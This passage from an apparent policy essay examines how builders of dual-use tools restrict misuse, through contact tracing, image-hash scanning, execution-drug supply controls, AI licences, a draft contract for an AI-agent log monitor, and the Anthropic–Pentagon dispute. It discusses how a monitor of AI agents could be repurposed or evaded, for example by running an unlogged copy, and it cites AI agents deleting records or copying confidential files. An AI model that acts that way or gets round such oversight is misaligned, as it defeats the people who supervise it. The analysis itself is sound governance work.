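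Builders may not be able to rely on the public to abandon a tool when its purpose widens. Defenders of the private design argued that people would not install an app they distrusted. Finland's app gained a million users in its first day, nearly a fifth of the population, and its developers credit the emphasis on privacy. But TraceTogether had reached 78% of Singapore's residents by January 2021, and the figure passed 80% in the weeks after the disclosure about the police. These figures include everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a wearable token, whether or not they kept using it.

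### Two companies as gatekeepers

The private design spread partly because Apple and Google controlled the phones. iPhones stopped apps from scanning for Bluetooth signals in the background, which made independent tracing apps unreliable. Balakrishnan said repeated talks with Apple had produced no satisfactory solution, so Singapore developed the wearable token. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had wanted a central database but abandoned its first app because of the same iPhone restriction.

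Governments that wanted changes to the companies' system had little success. Sharon reports that France asked for help with a central design, but the companies would support only decentralised ones. A Latvian official described running "into a Silicon Valley-built brick wall". Sharon objects that privacy was only one of the values at stake, and that unelected companies were setting health policy for whole countries.

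In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update to the NHS app for England and Wales because it would have encouraged infected users to upload a list of places they had visited. The companies did not allow apps on their system to collect location data. Meyer (2021), in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles*, reports that the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, was uneasy about the companies' power but more worried about how much personal data the government wanted.

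This safeguard is stronger evidence than the quiet months in Singapore because it held against a government that wanted to bypass it. But the companies' rule covered only their own system, so it did not apply to the separate app Scotland already used to collect venue histories.

The ban on location data was a company policy that Apple and Google could have dropped, whereas no government could extract a contact list from the DP-3T server, because the server never received one. Sharon cites a warning from the privacy researcher Jaap-Henk Hoepman that building contact tracing into the operating system gave the companies a dormant capacity for mass surveillance, and that they could easily convert the system to a central design.

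### A scanner that cannot tell what it is looking for

Technology companies find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing users' files with a list. They normally compare *perceptual hashes* rather than the pictures themselves. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits, computed from a picture, that stays nearly the same if somebody resizes or slightly edits the picture. End-to-end encryption prevents companies from making this comparison on their servers, because only the sender and the recipient can read the files.

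In *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University looked for a way to match images without giving up the encryption. In their system, the user's device and the server work together to perform a calculation on the hash of one image. According to *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, from the internet standards body IETF, the server learns whether the hash is on the list or, in another version, whether it is close to one on the list.

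The rule for a close match is

d(h(*x*), *f*) ≤ δ for at least one *f* in *F*

where h(*x*) is the hash of the user's image, *F* is the list of forbidden hashes, d counts the bits that differ, and δ is the largest difference allowed. The rule does not depend on what the images show. If somebody replaced the hashes in *F* with those of protest posters, the software would make the same calculation and report people who had the posters.

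Users would find the change hard to detect. They could not check the original images, since possessing them is a crime in most countries, and a hash does not show whether it came from an abuse image or a poster. The encryption kept the server from seeing innocent users' pictures, but it could not control what the people who compiled the list put on it.

Kulshrestha and Mayer publicly warned that their system was dangerous because others could repurpose it. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, notes that Apple then announced a nearly identical system. Apple made the announcement in August 2021, and its system was for photos that users stored in iCloud. Apple's researchers had described versions in which the server learned details of the matching images only if the number of matches passed a threshold. A threshold makes it less likely that one false match will expose an innocent person,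 but if the system were repurposed to find banned posters, the threshold would not protect a dissident with a large collection of them.

Apple promised to refuse any government order to scan for other kinds of image, as The Markup reported. That promise depended on Apple remaining willing and legally able to refuse. A stronger design might accept only hashes that child-protection organisations in several countries had supplied independently. No government could then add an image by itself, although users would still have to trust the organisations.

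Apple had dropped the plan by December 2022. In *Attorney General v. Apple, Inc* (2026), filed that February, West Virginia's attorney general alleges that Apple dropped it to protect its brand and market share. According to the suit, Apple made 267 reports of abuse material in 2023, while Google made more than 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. These companies run different services, so the gap does not measure how much the scanner would have found. But abandoning the scanner was certainly worse for children whose images were circulating, and the suit treats Apple's failure to detect such material adequately as negligence and a design defect. A builder who withholds a safety tool because it might be misused may therefore have to defend that decision in court.

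### Choosing limits for AI tools

An AI monitor has the same weakness as the image scanner, because whoever controls the list of things to flag can change what it looks for. The table lists six measures a builder might consider. It includes open release because builders often offer it as a safeguard, although it removes restrictions on use.

| Measure | Redirection it can block | Who can remove it | Cost in usefulness |
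|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | A customer turning the tool on new targets | The host; a customer can also switch to its own tool | Customers must share sensitive data and depend on the host |
| Narrow outputs | Use of a safety alert to identify or profile people | Whoever can edit the software | Investigators get less detail |
| Aggregate reporting | Singling out individuals | Whoever holds the individual records | Reports cannot stop a particular incident |
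| Logs the sponsor cannot alter | Secret changes to targets, or secretly switching the tool off | The sponsor, by running an unlogged copy | Extra work, and another record to protect |
| Verified-user access | Reversal by unapproved outsiders | The provider that checks users | Delays, and exclusion of some legitimate users |
| Open release | Hidden functions in the published version | Nobody can recall the copies | The builder loses nearly all later control |

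Builders keep more control over a tool when they host it than when they hand over a copy. A host can see requests and cut off a customer, as OpenAI did when it banned the accounts of users working on surveillance software. If those users had been running a downloaded model on their own computers, OpenAI could not have banned them and probably would not have noticed what they were doing. A sponsor with a copy of a monitor can also retrain it, and the builder has no technical way to stop this.

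Hosting works best when the tool is hard to replace. Google's probes are not hard to replace, since any company with access to its own model's activations could train similar ones. Some customers will refuse hosting because they cannot send secret material to an outside company, and the Pentagon objects to vendors limiting how it uses their products. Hosting also doesn't prevent misuse by the host, and for a monitor built inside an AI company, the host is the researchers' own employer.

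A monitor for AI agents could return only "allow" or "stop", without naming the employee who gave the agent its task. This would make it less useful for judging staff, but the employer usually has the agent's full logs for other reasons, such as repairing faults, and could search them with different software. DP-3T, a contact-tracing protocol, gave stronger protection because it created no central record of people's contacts. The closest equivalent for an AI monitor is to remove names before storing the logs, but this makes it harder to trace an incident to a stolen account.

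Limiting what a tool reports also does not limit what it can be used to look for. The Princeton scanner returned little more than a yes or no about each image, which would have been enough for a censor.

Aggregate reports show patterns without describing each person's behaviour. Anthropic uses its Clio system to produce this kind of report on how people use its models. To protect individuals' privacy, such reports need a minimum group size and some control over repeated questions. If one report shows seven alerts for a team of 20 and a second shows six for the same team without one member, the manager can work out that this person triggered one. Even a well-designed report cannot stop an agent while it is deleting files, so a company that wants protection from such incidents will still need a monitor that examines individual actions.

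**Logs that show tampering.** A builder can connect log entries with the same kind of one-way function that DP-3T used. Each entry gets a value

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the new entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the value for the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes every later value. If an outsider regularly receives the latest value, the sponsor cannot rewrite earlier entries without the outsider being able to detect it. Without the outsider, the sponsor could recalculate the whole chain.

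Such a log could record changes to the monitor's list of targets, who receives its alerts and when it was off, without containing employees' messages. An inspector could see that a company had added "complaints about management" to a list that used to cover sabotage. The log would not prevent the change, and it would miss a second monitor running elsewhere. Singapore's government promised to log which officers accessed contact-tracing data, but a log that only officials can inspect gives outsiders little reassurance.

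**Verified users.** Some questions are harmless from one person but dangerous from another. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that AI providers sort sensitive answers into categories and require suitable credentials for each. An identity check might be enough for moderately risky biology, while the most dangerous material would require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2 per user. Even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to only an estimated 0.85% of requests.

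Verifying users' credentials could limit who uses an interpretability tool to make a model more deceptive. It would keep out anonymous users, but a police force or large company may have good credentials and still want to use the tool for a purpose it wasn't built for. Verification also links real names to requests, creating a record that somebody could use for surveillance. Researchers from countries where the required certificates aren't available may lose access too.

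Wybitul also suggests a way to make the check harder to bypass. The developer would remove sensitive knowledge from the main model and put it in separate modules that work only when needed. A user who kept a module from activating to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge inside it. As with DP-3T, getting around the safeguard would remove what the attacker wanted. Wybitul describes the proposal as theoretical, and it would not stop the provider from approving the wrong users.

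**Open release.** Outsiders can inspect a published tool, such as Anthropic's Bloom, for hidden functions and use it to check powerful institutions without asking permission.

Singapore published TraceTogether's code too. Readers could see from the code how the app collected data, but not that the police had a legal right to demand that data. Publishing code also cannot prove that a sponsor is running the published version. To check, an outsider needs access to the working system or a reliable way to compare it with the public code.

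## Limits written into contracts and licences

A builder that cannot design out an unwanted use can forbid it in a contract. But the contract binds only the people who sign it, and the organisation that misuses the product may be a later buyer who signed nothing. Drug companies ran into this problem when American prisons used their medicines for executions. State governments ran these prisons, had death sentences to carry out, and could change the law in their own favour.

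### Lundbeck restricts pentobarbital

Most American executions are by lethal injection. In early 2011 the only US manufacturer of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that states relied on, announced it would not resume production. Several states switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use to treat seizures and vets use to put animals down. The Danish company Lundbeck made an injectable version, Nembutal, at a plant in Kansas.

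Lundbeck first asked prisons to stop using Nembutal in executions. By May 2011 it had written to prisons in 11 states and none had replied, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Provider of New Drug for U.S. Executions Faces Ethical Dilemma* (2025). The company kept the drug on the market because patients with severe epilepsy needed it, but that July it changed how it sold Nembutal.

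1. Lundbeck stopped using several distributors and supplied the drug only through a specialty pharmacy, which shipped it straight to health care facilities. The industry calls this a "drop-ship" programme.
2. Every buyer had to sign a promise not to pass the drug on.
3. Lundbeck reviewed each order before shipping and turned down prisons in states that were carrying out executions.
4. The company would take action against any distributor who broke the agreement, its chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, said in Bioscience Technology's *Danes restrict use of death penalty drug* (2011).

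By reviewing orders, Lundbeck would catch a prison that ordered openly, and the signed promise was meant to stop a dealer from buying on a prison's behalf. Drug makers already shipped about 9% of their products this way, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World, so Lundbeck did not have to invent a new system. One consultant told the publication that Lundbeck could also use the programme to prove it had done everything it could. Lundbeck had never sold directly to prisons and said it could offer no guarantee, and neither step could recover the stock prisons already had. When Lundbeck sold Nembutal to the American company Akorn at the end of 2011, Akorn agreed to keep the restrictions.

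### Pfizer and the last open supply

Lundbeck's terms covered one drug, and a state could switch to another. Some of the alternatives came from Hospira, an American manufacturer that Pfizer bought in 2015. Hospira already limited their distribution, but its system had "critical flaws", according to a shareholder proposal. In a January letter, Pfizer (2016) argued that it could keep the proposal off the ballot because the proposal concerned ordinary business, but it tightened the system four months later.

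Pfizer's May 2016 policy restricted seven drugs, including the sedative midazolam and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. Pfizer would sell them only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, who could not resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that the drugs were for patient care. Pfizer also said it would monitor compliance.

Pfizer's block on sales of its drugs for executions had little immediate effect because Hospira had already imposed limits. But Dyer (2016) reported in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* that all 25 manufacturers with federal approval to make potential execution drugs now opposed this use. A state could no longer get around one company's terms by openly buying from a competitor.

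Berger (2020), in *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, traces the companies' position to a mixture of European export rules, activists, medical ethics and worried investors, rather than a joint campaign. One financial firm withdrew $70 million from the drug maker Mylan because Mylan could not guarantee that its products would not be used in executions. Such pressure gave the companies a commercial reason to enforce their terms, and a small research group may not have one.

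### Why one company won in Nevada

Nevada planned to execute Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals, on 11 July 2018. One of the state's drugs had expired, so prison officials bought Alvogen's midazolam from the distributor Cardinal Health without telling Cardinal what it was for. That April, Alvogen had written to the governors and prison directors of every death-penalty state, objecting to the drug's use in executions. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's account of Alvogen's legal complaint, Nevada had the drug sent to a state office more than 200 miles from the prison.

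Alvogen sued just before the execution date, and two other manufacturers, Hikma and Sandoz, joined the suit. Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez criticised how Nevada had acquired all three companies' drugs, but her September 2018 ruling barred the state only from using Alvogen's midazolam. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Alvogen's contract with Cardinal specifically prohibited sales for executions. Hikma and Sandoz had made their objections known, but they could not show that they had sales controls with Cardinal when Nevada bought their drugs.

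This comparison is unusually clear evidence of what a written restriction adds, because the state, the distributor and the judge were the same for all three companies. Nevada had signed no agreement with Alvogen, but it lost because its officials knew about the restriction when they bought the drug and so could not claim to be innocent purchasers. The prison pharmacy director had asked whether to order more midazolam, because she was certain the supplier would cut her off once the press found out.

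Gonzalez also accepted that an execution would damage the manufacturers' reputations in ways that money could not repair, including lost sales and difficulty recruiting staff. Without that finding, the court might have allowed the execution and awarded damages later.

But the ruling is a weak precedent, because the Nevada Supreme Court never decided whether Gonzalez was right. Dozier killed himself in prison, and in 2019 the court found the dispute moot because the state had scheduled no other execution and the midazolam was about to expire. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmakers drop lawsuit as Nevada returns unused execution drugs* (2020) describes a settlement under which Nevada returned the expired drugs for a refund. The attorney general acknowledged that the state had no drugs left for an execution.

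Manufacturers had less success in Arkansas. In April 2017, two of them told a court that executions with their medicines would breach "contractual supply-chain controls", according to Fortune's *These Two Drug Companies Want to Legally Block Executions in Arkansas* (2017). The state still executed four men that month. The distributor McKesson also sued Arkansas, but the drugs expired before a court could hear evidence.

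Expiry helped the drug manufacturers more than it helps most builders of safety tools. When a state's drugs run out or expire, it has to find a seller again, which gives the manufacturer another chance to refuse. A downloaded program can run for years unless the builder gives it a licence key that expires.

### How the states found other suppliers

Some states first bought thiopental from foreign dealers, including one in London and one in Kolkata. In 2011 federal drug agents confiscated supplies from at least six states that had no import permits. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop unapproved thiopental at the border. Neither the seizures nor the order depended on the manufacturers' contracts. The Justice Department argued in 2019 that the FDA has no authority over execution drugs.

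Compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, proved more useful to the states. They make the injection themselves, so the big manufacturers' distribution agreements don't apply to them. Their professional association discouraged members from taking part in executions, but a state needs only one willing pharmacy. Texas used a pharmacy near San Antonio from 2019 until at least late 2023. Inspectors had cited it more than a dozen times over the previous decade, according to NPR's *Unmarked cars and secret orders* (2024).

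More than a dozen states have also passed "shield" laws that hide their suppliers' names. Indiana's law is especially strong. According to Indiana Public Media's *New records show additional Indiana dollars paid for last round of execution* (2026), nobody can obtain a supplier's identity even as evidence in court, and pharmacy and medical licensing boards have no oversight of the suppliers. A manufacturer whose drug leaked to Indiana would therefore struggle to bring the kind of case that Alvogen won.

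South Carolina's supply of lethal injection drugs ran out in 2013. In May 2023 the state passed a shield law that let it promise suppliers secrecy, and four months later it announced that it had bought pentobarbital. PBS's *After a 12-year pause, South Carolina secures drug to resume lethal injections* reports that the state's prison director swore he and his staff had made more than 1,300 contacts since 2013 and had found a supplier only with the new law. But the agency's press release, quoted by FITSNews (2023), dates those contacts to the months after the law passed. Secrecy looks decisive in the director's account, but if the press release is right, almost every supplier refused even when the state could promise it.

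Suppliers of execution drugs seem to fear exposure. A Texas pharmacy swore in 2018 that it would stop selling to the state if anyone revealed its name. ABC News' *State seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting execution drug* (2026) quotes a Tennessee prison employee as saying that one supplier broke off contact in 2024 after its identity came out. Both the pharmacy and the employee wanted the names kept secret, so they had a reason to exaggerate the risk.

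The restrictions also made the drugs much more expensive. Indiana paid $275,000 for six vials of pentobarbital in October 2026 and executed Jeffrey Weisheit the following month. *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe* (Rahman, 2026) reports his lawyers' claims that a hospital would have paid $9,000 and that the drugs came from a pharmacy in danger of losing its licence. Indiana did not confirm the claim about the pharmacy. Paying about 30 times the lawyers' hospital figure did not deter the state, and the high price may have attracted suppliers with little to lose.

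Other states changed the method of execution. In 2025 South Carolina used a firing squad and Louisiana used nitrogen gas. If lethal injection and electrocution are unavailable, Florida now allows any method that courts have not found unconstitutional.

These workarounds disadvantaged prisoners, whose lawyers cannot easily check the quality of a drug from a secret supplier. In September 2026 Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee, and the state is trying to stop her lawyers from testing the leftover drug. Her lawyers think the drug probably pooled in her arms, so the supplier may not have been at fault, but secrecy makes it harder to find out.

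### Did the restrictions reduce executions?

Executions fell for years after 2011 and then rose sharply. The figures in the table come from ProCon, the Los Angeles Times' *Executions in the U.S. in 2021 hit a three-decade low with 11* (2021) and the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida's outlier status* (2026). The figure for the latest year comes from KSL's *Florida conducts record 20th execution of 2026* (2026), plus an execution in Texas later the same day.

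| Year | Executions | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | The modern peak |
| 2010 | 46 | Last full year before Lundbeck's restrictions |
| 2012 | 43 | First full year after them |
| 2016 | 20 | Pfizer's policy; legal uncertainty halted executions in Florida for much of the year |
| 2021 | 11 | The pandemic disrupted courts and prisons |
| 2024 | 25 | Executions had partly recovered |
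| 2025 | 47 | Florida alone carried out 19 |
| 2026, to 19 November | 39 | Florida alone carried out 20 |

Executions had already halved between 1999 and 2010, before manufacturers' terms became an obstacle. New death sentences also fell, from 316 in 1996 to 104 in 2010 and 31 in 2019. Public support for the death penalty dropped over the same period, and some governors suspended executions. The national figures therefore can't show how much of the later decline was due to the restrictions.

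Histories of individual states are better evidence. Berger cites a count of twelve states in which problems with lethal injection had put executions on hold. South Carolina's long search for drugs shows that some of the shortages were real. But Berger suspects that officials in states where the death penalty was less popular had little desire to search hard, since other states kept finding drugs.

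The recent rise in executions does not prove that the restrictions have collapsed either. Much of it came from Florida, where the governor can sign death warrants alone and has done so far more often than his predecessors. The rest of the country carried out 28 executions in 2025, not many more than the national total of 25 the year before. Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026) quotes the head of the Death Penalty Information Center as saying that federal encouragement may also have contributed. One of Florida's three drugs, rocuronium bromide, is on Pfizer's restricted list, but other companies also make it, and the state's secrecy law hides where Florida gets it.

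The manufacturers mainly wanted to keep their own products out of executions. As far as outsiders can tell, most of them succeeded, and the states' turn to compounding pharmacies suggests that the ordinary supply had run out. Activists who hoped to end executions got a delay of more than a decade in some states.

### What a patent adds to a gene-editing licence

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR, a method for cutting and changing DNA at a chosen place. In 2016 it licensed the method to the seed company Monsanto for use in agriculture, with three exclusions. Monsanto could not make *gene drives*, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. It could not produce sterile seeds that force farmers to buy new ones every year, or use the method to develop tobacco products. The Broad's terms for medical uses also rule out changes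 to the human germline, meaning changes that a child would inherit.

A contract alone would bind only Monsanto, but a patent lets its owner sue anyone who uses the invention without permission in the country that granted it, whether or not they signed a contract. A licensee who uses CRISPR for an excluded purpose may be infringing the patent as well as breaking the contract. The Broad would have had an easier case than Alvogen did, because it would not need to prove that someone outside the contract knew about the restriction.

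A patent gives the builder only limited control. It normally lasts 20 years from filing, and it can be revoked before then. In 2020 the European Patent Office upheld its revocation of one of the Broad Institute's main CRISPR patents over a defect in the paperwork. If the builder sells a finished product, the patent may give no control over what the buyer does next, as the US Supreme Court ruled in a 2017 case about printer cartridges. A patent also can't stop the US government from using the invention, although the government has to pay compensation.

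Nobody appears to have reported a breach of the Broad's ethical terms, and no lawsuit over them is publicly known. This is weak evidence that the terms work. Monsanto had already promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, so at least one of the exclusions barred something it had publicly renounced. The best-known use of CRISPR that the terms would have forbidden happened outside any such licence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for illegal medical practice, but no patent holder had tried to punish him.

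A breach of an agricultural licence would be fairly easy to detect. Competitors can buy a seed and test whether its offspring grow, and scientists can look for a gene drive in wild insects. An agency that uses an AI monitor on its staff puts no comparable product on the market for outsiders to test.

### DeepMind's conditions after the sale

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, it reportedly accepted two conditions from DeepMind's founders: it would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and it would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, later confirmed the military condition in interviews. The companies never published the wording of the conditions or named the board's members.

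Lundbeck's terms survived the sale of Nembutal because Akorn agreed to continue them, but Akorn had little reason to want prison customers. Google, which bought DeepMind, was a large company whose interests could change. After the sale, it owned the technology and employed the people who had asked for the conditions. The founders could object or resign, but outsiders do not know whether anyone kept a right to take Google to court. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for more independence, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

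In 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles were company policy, so Google could change them without anyone else's consent.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The combined unit develops Gemini, the model that Google sells to businesses and governments, so it became hard to tell which technology the 2014 conditions covered. The following year nearly 200 employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, as *Time* magazine reported, but they had no contract term to enforce.

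In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its principles. Hassabis, who had wanted the original condition, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. That July the US Defense Department gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and in December the department made Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for its roughly three million personnel.

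No one can tell whether Google broke the sale agreement without seeing it. The conditions may have expired, applied only to DeepMind's earlier work or ended by mutual consent. They were meant to keep DeepMind's work out of military hands, and did so for a time at most. The founders would have been in a stronger position if they had published the conditions and given an independent body the right to enforce them.

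### Responsible-use licences for AI models

A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can use the licence to restrict how people use it. The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under a RAIL licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the model but forbids a list of harmful uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include the same restrictions. Daniel McDuff and colleagues reported in 2024 that more than 40,000 repositories of models and software had adopted RAIL licences.

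Such a clause tries to solve the resale problem that Lundbeck handled with signed promises. Lundbeck could refuse the next order, but a RAIL developer has already handed over everything a violator needs. The Stable Diffusion licence gives its developers the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but they have little power to do so when a copy runs on a computer they can't reach. It is also unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. If it doesn't, the developer may have to rely on contract law against someone who got the model from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

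Meta's Llama licence shows how enforcement can fail. It prohibited military use, but in June 2024 Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army, described a military intelligence tool they had built from an early Llama model. Reuters reported on the tool that November. Meta called the use unauthorised, but no lawsuit has been reported, and the company could not withdraw the researchers' copy of the model.

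The foreign army's breach of the licence came to light because the researchers published a paper. A secret user would have been much harder to find. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta made an exception to its ban for American national security agencies and their contractors.

No court is known to have enforced a RAIL licence's ban on harmful uses. The licences may still influence companies that want to avoid legal trouble, since a cautious lawyer will read the terms before approving a model. They also make it easier for a website to remove a model when its licence has been broken. A police force or an army that has decided to use a model has much less to fear from the licence. Enforcement is better documented for hosted services, as with OpenAI's account bans.

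### A hypothetical contract for a log monitor

Suppose a research group builds a monitor for the logs of AI agents. A government agency wants to run it on a closed network to catch AI agents that delete records or open files without permission. The agency keeps logs of its employees' activity in the same format, so the monitor could read those too. The group offers the monitor as a commercial product, so American procurement rules allow for a licence that restricts how the agency uses it.

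The table gives a possible draft in plain words. The draft assumes that the monitor keeps a tamper-evident record of its settings and that an outside inspector checks this record.

| Term | Draft wording | How a breach would come to light | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The agency may use the monitor only to detect harmful or unauthorised actions by AI agents. It may not run it on the activity logs of employees or contractors' staff, or use its alerts to judge their work. | The settings record shows a new source of logs, or an employee facing discipline learns where the evidence came from. | The research group, and the staff union, which the contract names as having its own right to enforce this term |
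| Resale limit | The agency may not give a copy to anyone, including another agency, until the recipient has signed these terms with the group. | An unknown user asks for support or a licence key, or the inspector finds a copy that is not on the agreed list. | The group, against the agency and against a recipient who knew of the limit |
| Audit right | An inspector accepted by both sides may examine the settings, sources and recipients of alerts every three months, and at other times with a week's notice. The inspector will not read messages. | The agency refuses a visit, or the record has a gap. | The inspector, by reporting to the group, the union and the agency's own watchdog |
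| Notice of changed use | The agency must give 30 days' written notice before it adds a source, a type of alert or a recipient. It may not start without the group's written consent. | The inspector compares the notices with the settings record. | The group, by refusing consent |
| Remedy | After a breach, the agency must stop the forbidden use within five days and delete the resulting alerts. If it does not, the group may stop updates at once and decline to renew the licence key, which lasts 90 days. | The inspector checks whether the use has stopped and the alerts are gone. | The group, without going to court first; a court can decide on damages |

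If, eight months later, the agency's security office added employees' email logs to find out who was talking to journalists, the change would appear in the settings record. At the next inspection, the inspector would see that the agency had added a source without notice and would tell the group and the union. The agency would then have five days to stop. If it refused, the monitor would receive no more updates and the key would expire within 90 days. In the worst case, the agency could read staff emails for three months before the inspection and another three before the key expired. Weekly checks of the settings by an inspector could shorten the first delay to a few days.

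The permitted-use term needs an exception, because agents' logs contain employees' instructions. If an agent copies confidential files, the agency has to find out whether an employee told it to. The contract could allow the agency to identify that employee after a serious alert, with written approval from someone outside the employee's chain of command. Without the exception, the agency would probably ignore the whole term after the first incident. But if the exception is too broad, the security office could describe any search for a leaker as an investigation of an agent.

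Requiring notice of changed use is more effective than the list of permitted uses, because it covers uses nobody anticipated. In Hart's terms, it gives the builder part of the residual control right that would otherwise belong to whoever possesses the software. The agency is likely to resist the requirement for the same reason. A compromise might let a neutral arbitrator approve a change if the builder unreasonably withholds consent.

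Switching off the monitor to punish a misuse would also leave the agency's AI agents unwatched, which could make an accident more likely. The drug makers did not face this problem to the same degree. The agency might count on the group being reluctant to take that risk. A better-designed key could disable new log sources first and let the agent monitor run for another 60 days while the agency finds a replacement.

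Going to court would probably be slow and achieve little. A supplier that sues a US federal agency for breach of contract can usually get only money, and the group would lose little income if the agency spied on its own staff. The contract could fix a sum in advance, but a court may refuse to enforce it if the sum looks like a punishment. The union has a stronger interest in suing because its members would suffer the harm. The contract would need careful drafting to give the union that right, and the agency may not agree to it.

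None of these terms would reveal an unlogged copy, so the group would depend on a leak to learn of one. Nevada's pharmacy director predicted that the press would expose her purchase in this way. The agency could also write its own monitor for staff logs, and the contract would not cover it. If the agency will accept only some of the terms, the group should give up the right to damages before the settings record and the inspector, because it cannot act on a breach it does not know about.

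## When a government insists on all lawful uses

A government can reject a supplier's restrictions. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic accept an *all-lawful-uses term*. This would let the department use Anthropic's AI model Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions, and the department formally labelled the company a risk to national security.

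The Pentagon's policy probably covers safety tools as well as general-purpose models like Claude, the subject of this dispute. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A contract to provide the Pentagon with an AI monitor as a service would presumably need the same language. American law generally lets agencies watch what their employees do on official computers, so the term would let an agency use a monitor built for AI agents to watch its own staff.

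### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules were looser for military users than for commercial ones. The military rules allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

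That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, Anthropic objected that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

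Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders. Lin points out in her order that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

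Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, although he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

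### Two statutes and two rulings

A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might allow someone to spy on or sabotage government systems. Hegseth used two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The D.C. Circuit appeals court issued the second ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, by two votes to one.

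| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
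| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |
| Result | Lin ruled against the designation, and also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider boycott | The exclusion stands |

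The Pentagon's case before Lin rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded with undisputed evidence that once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, see what users type or shut it down.

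The government's lawyers then stopped defending the memo's main claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. But they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The remaining basis for their case was the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic, which they linked to the company's statements in the press.

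Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, so her ruling did not require it to keep buying Claude. Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that she did not decide whether a company's restrictions on its product are themselves protected speech. Guariglia was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that supported Anthropic in court.

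The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law much more broadly. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that also backed Anthropic, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". A supplier that limits what its product will do can meet both definitions, even if it has good motives and announces the limits in advance.

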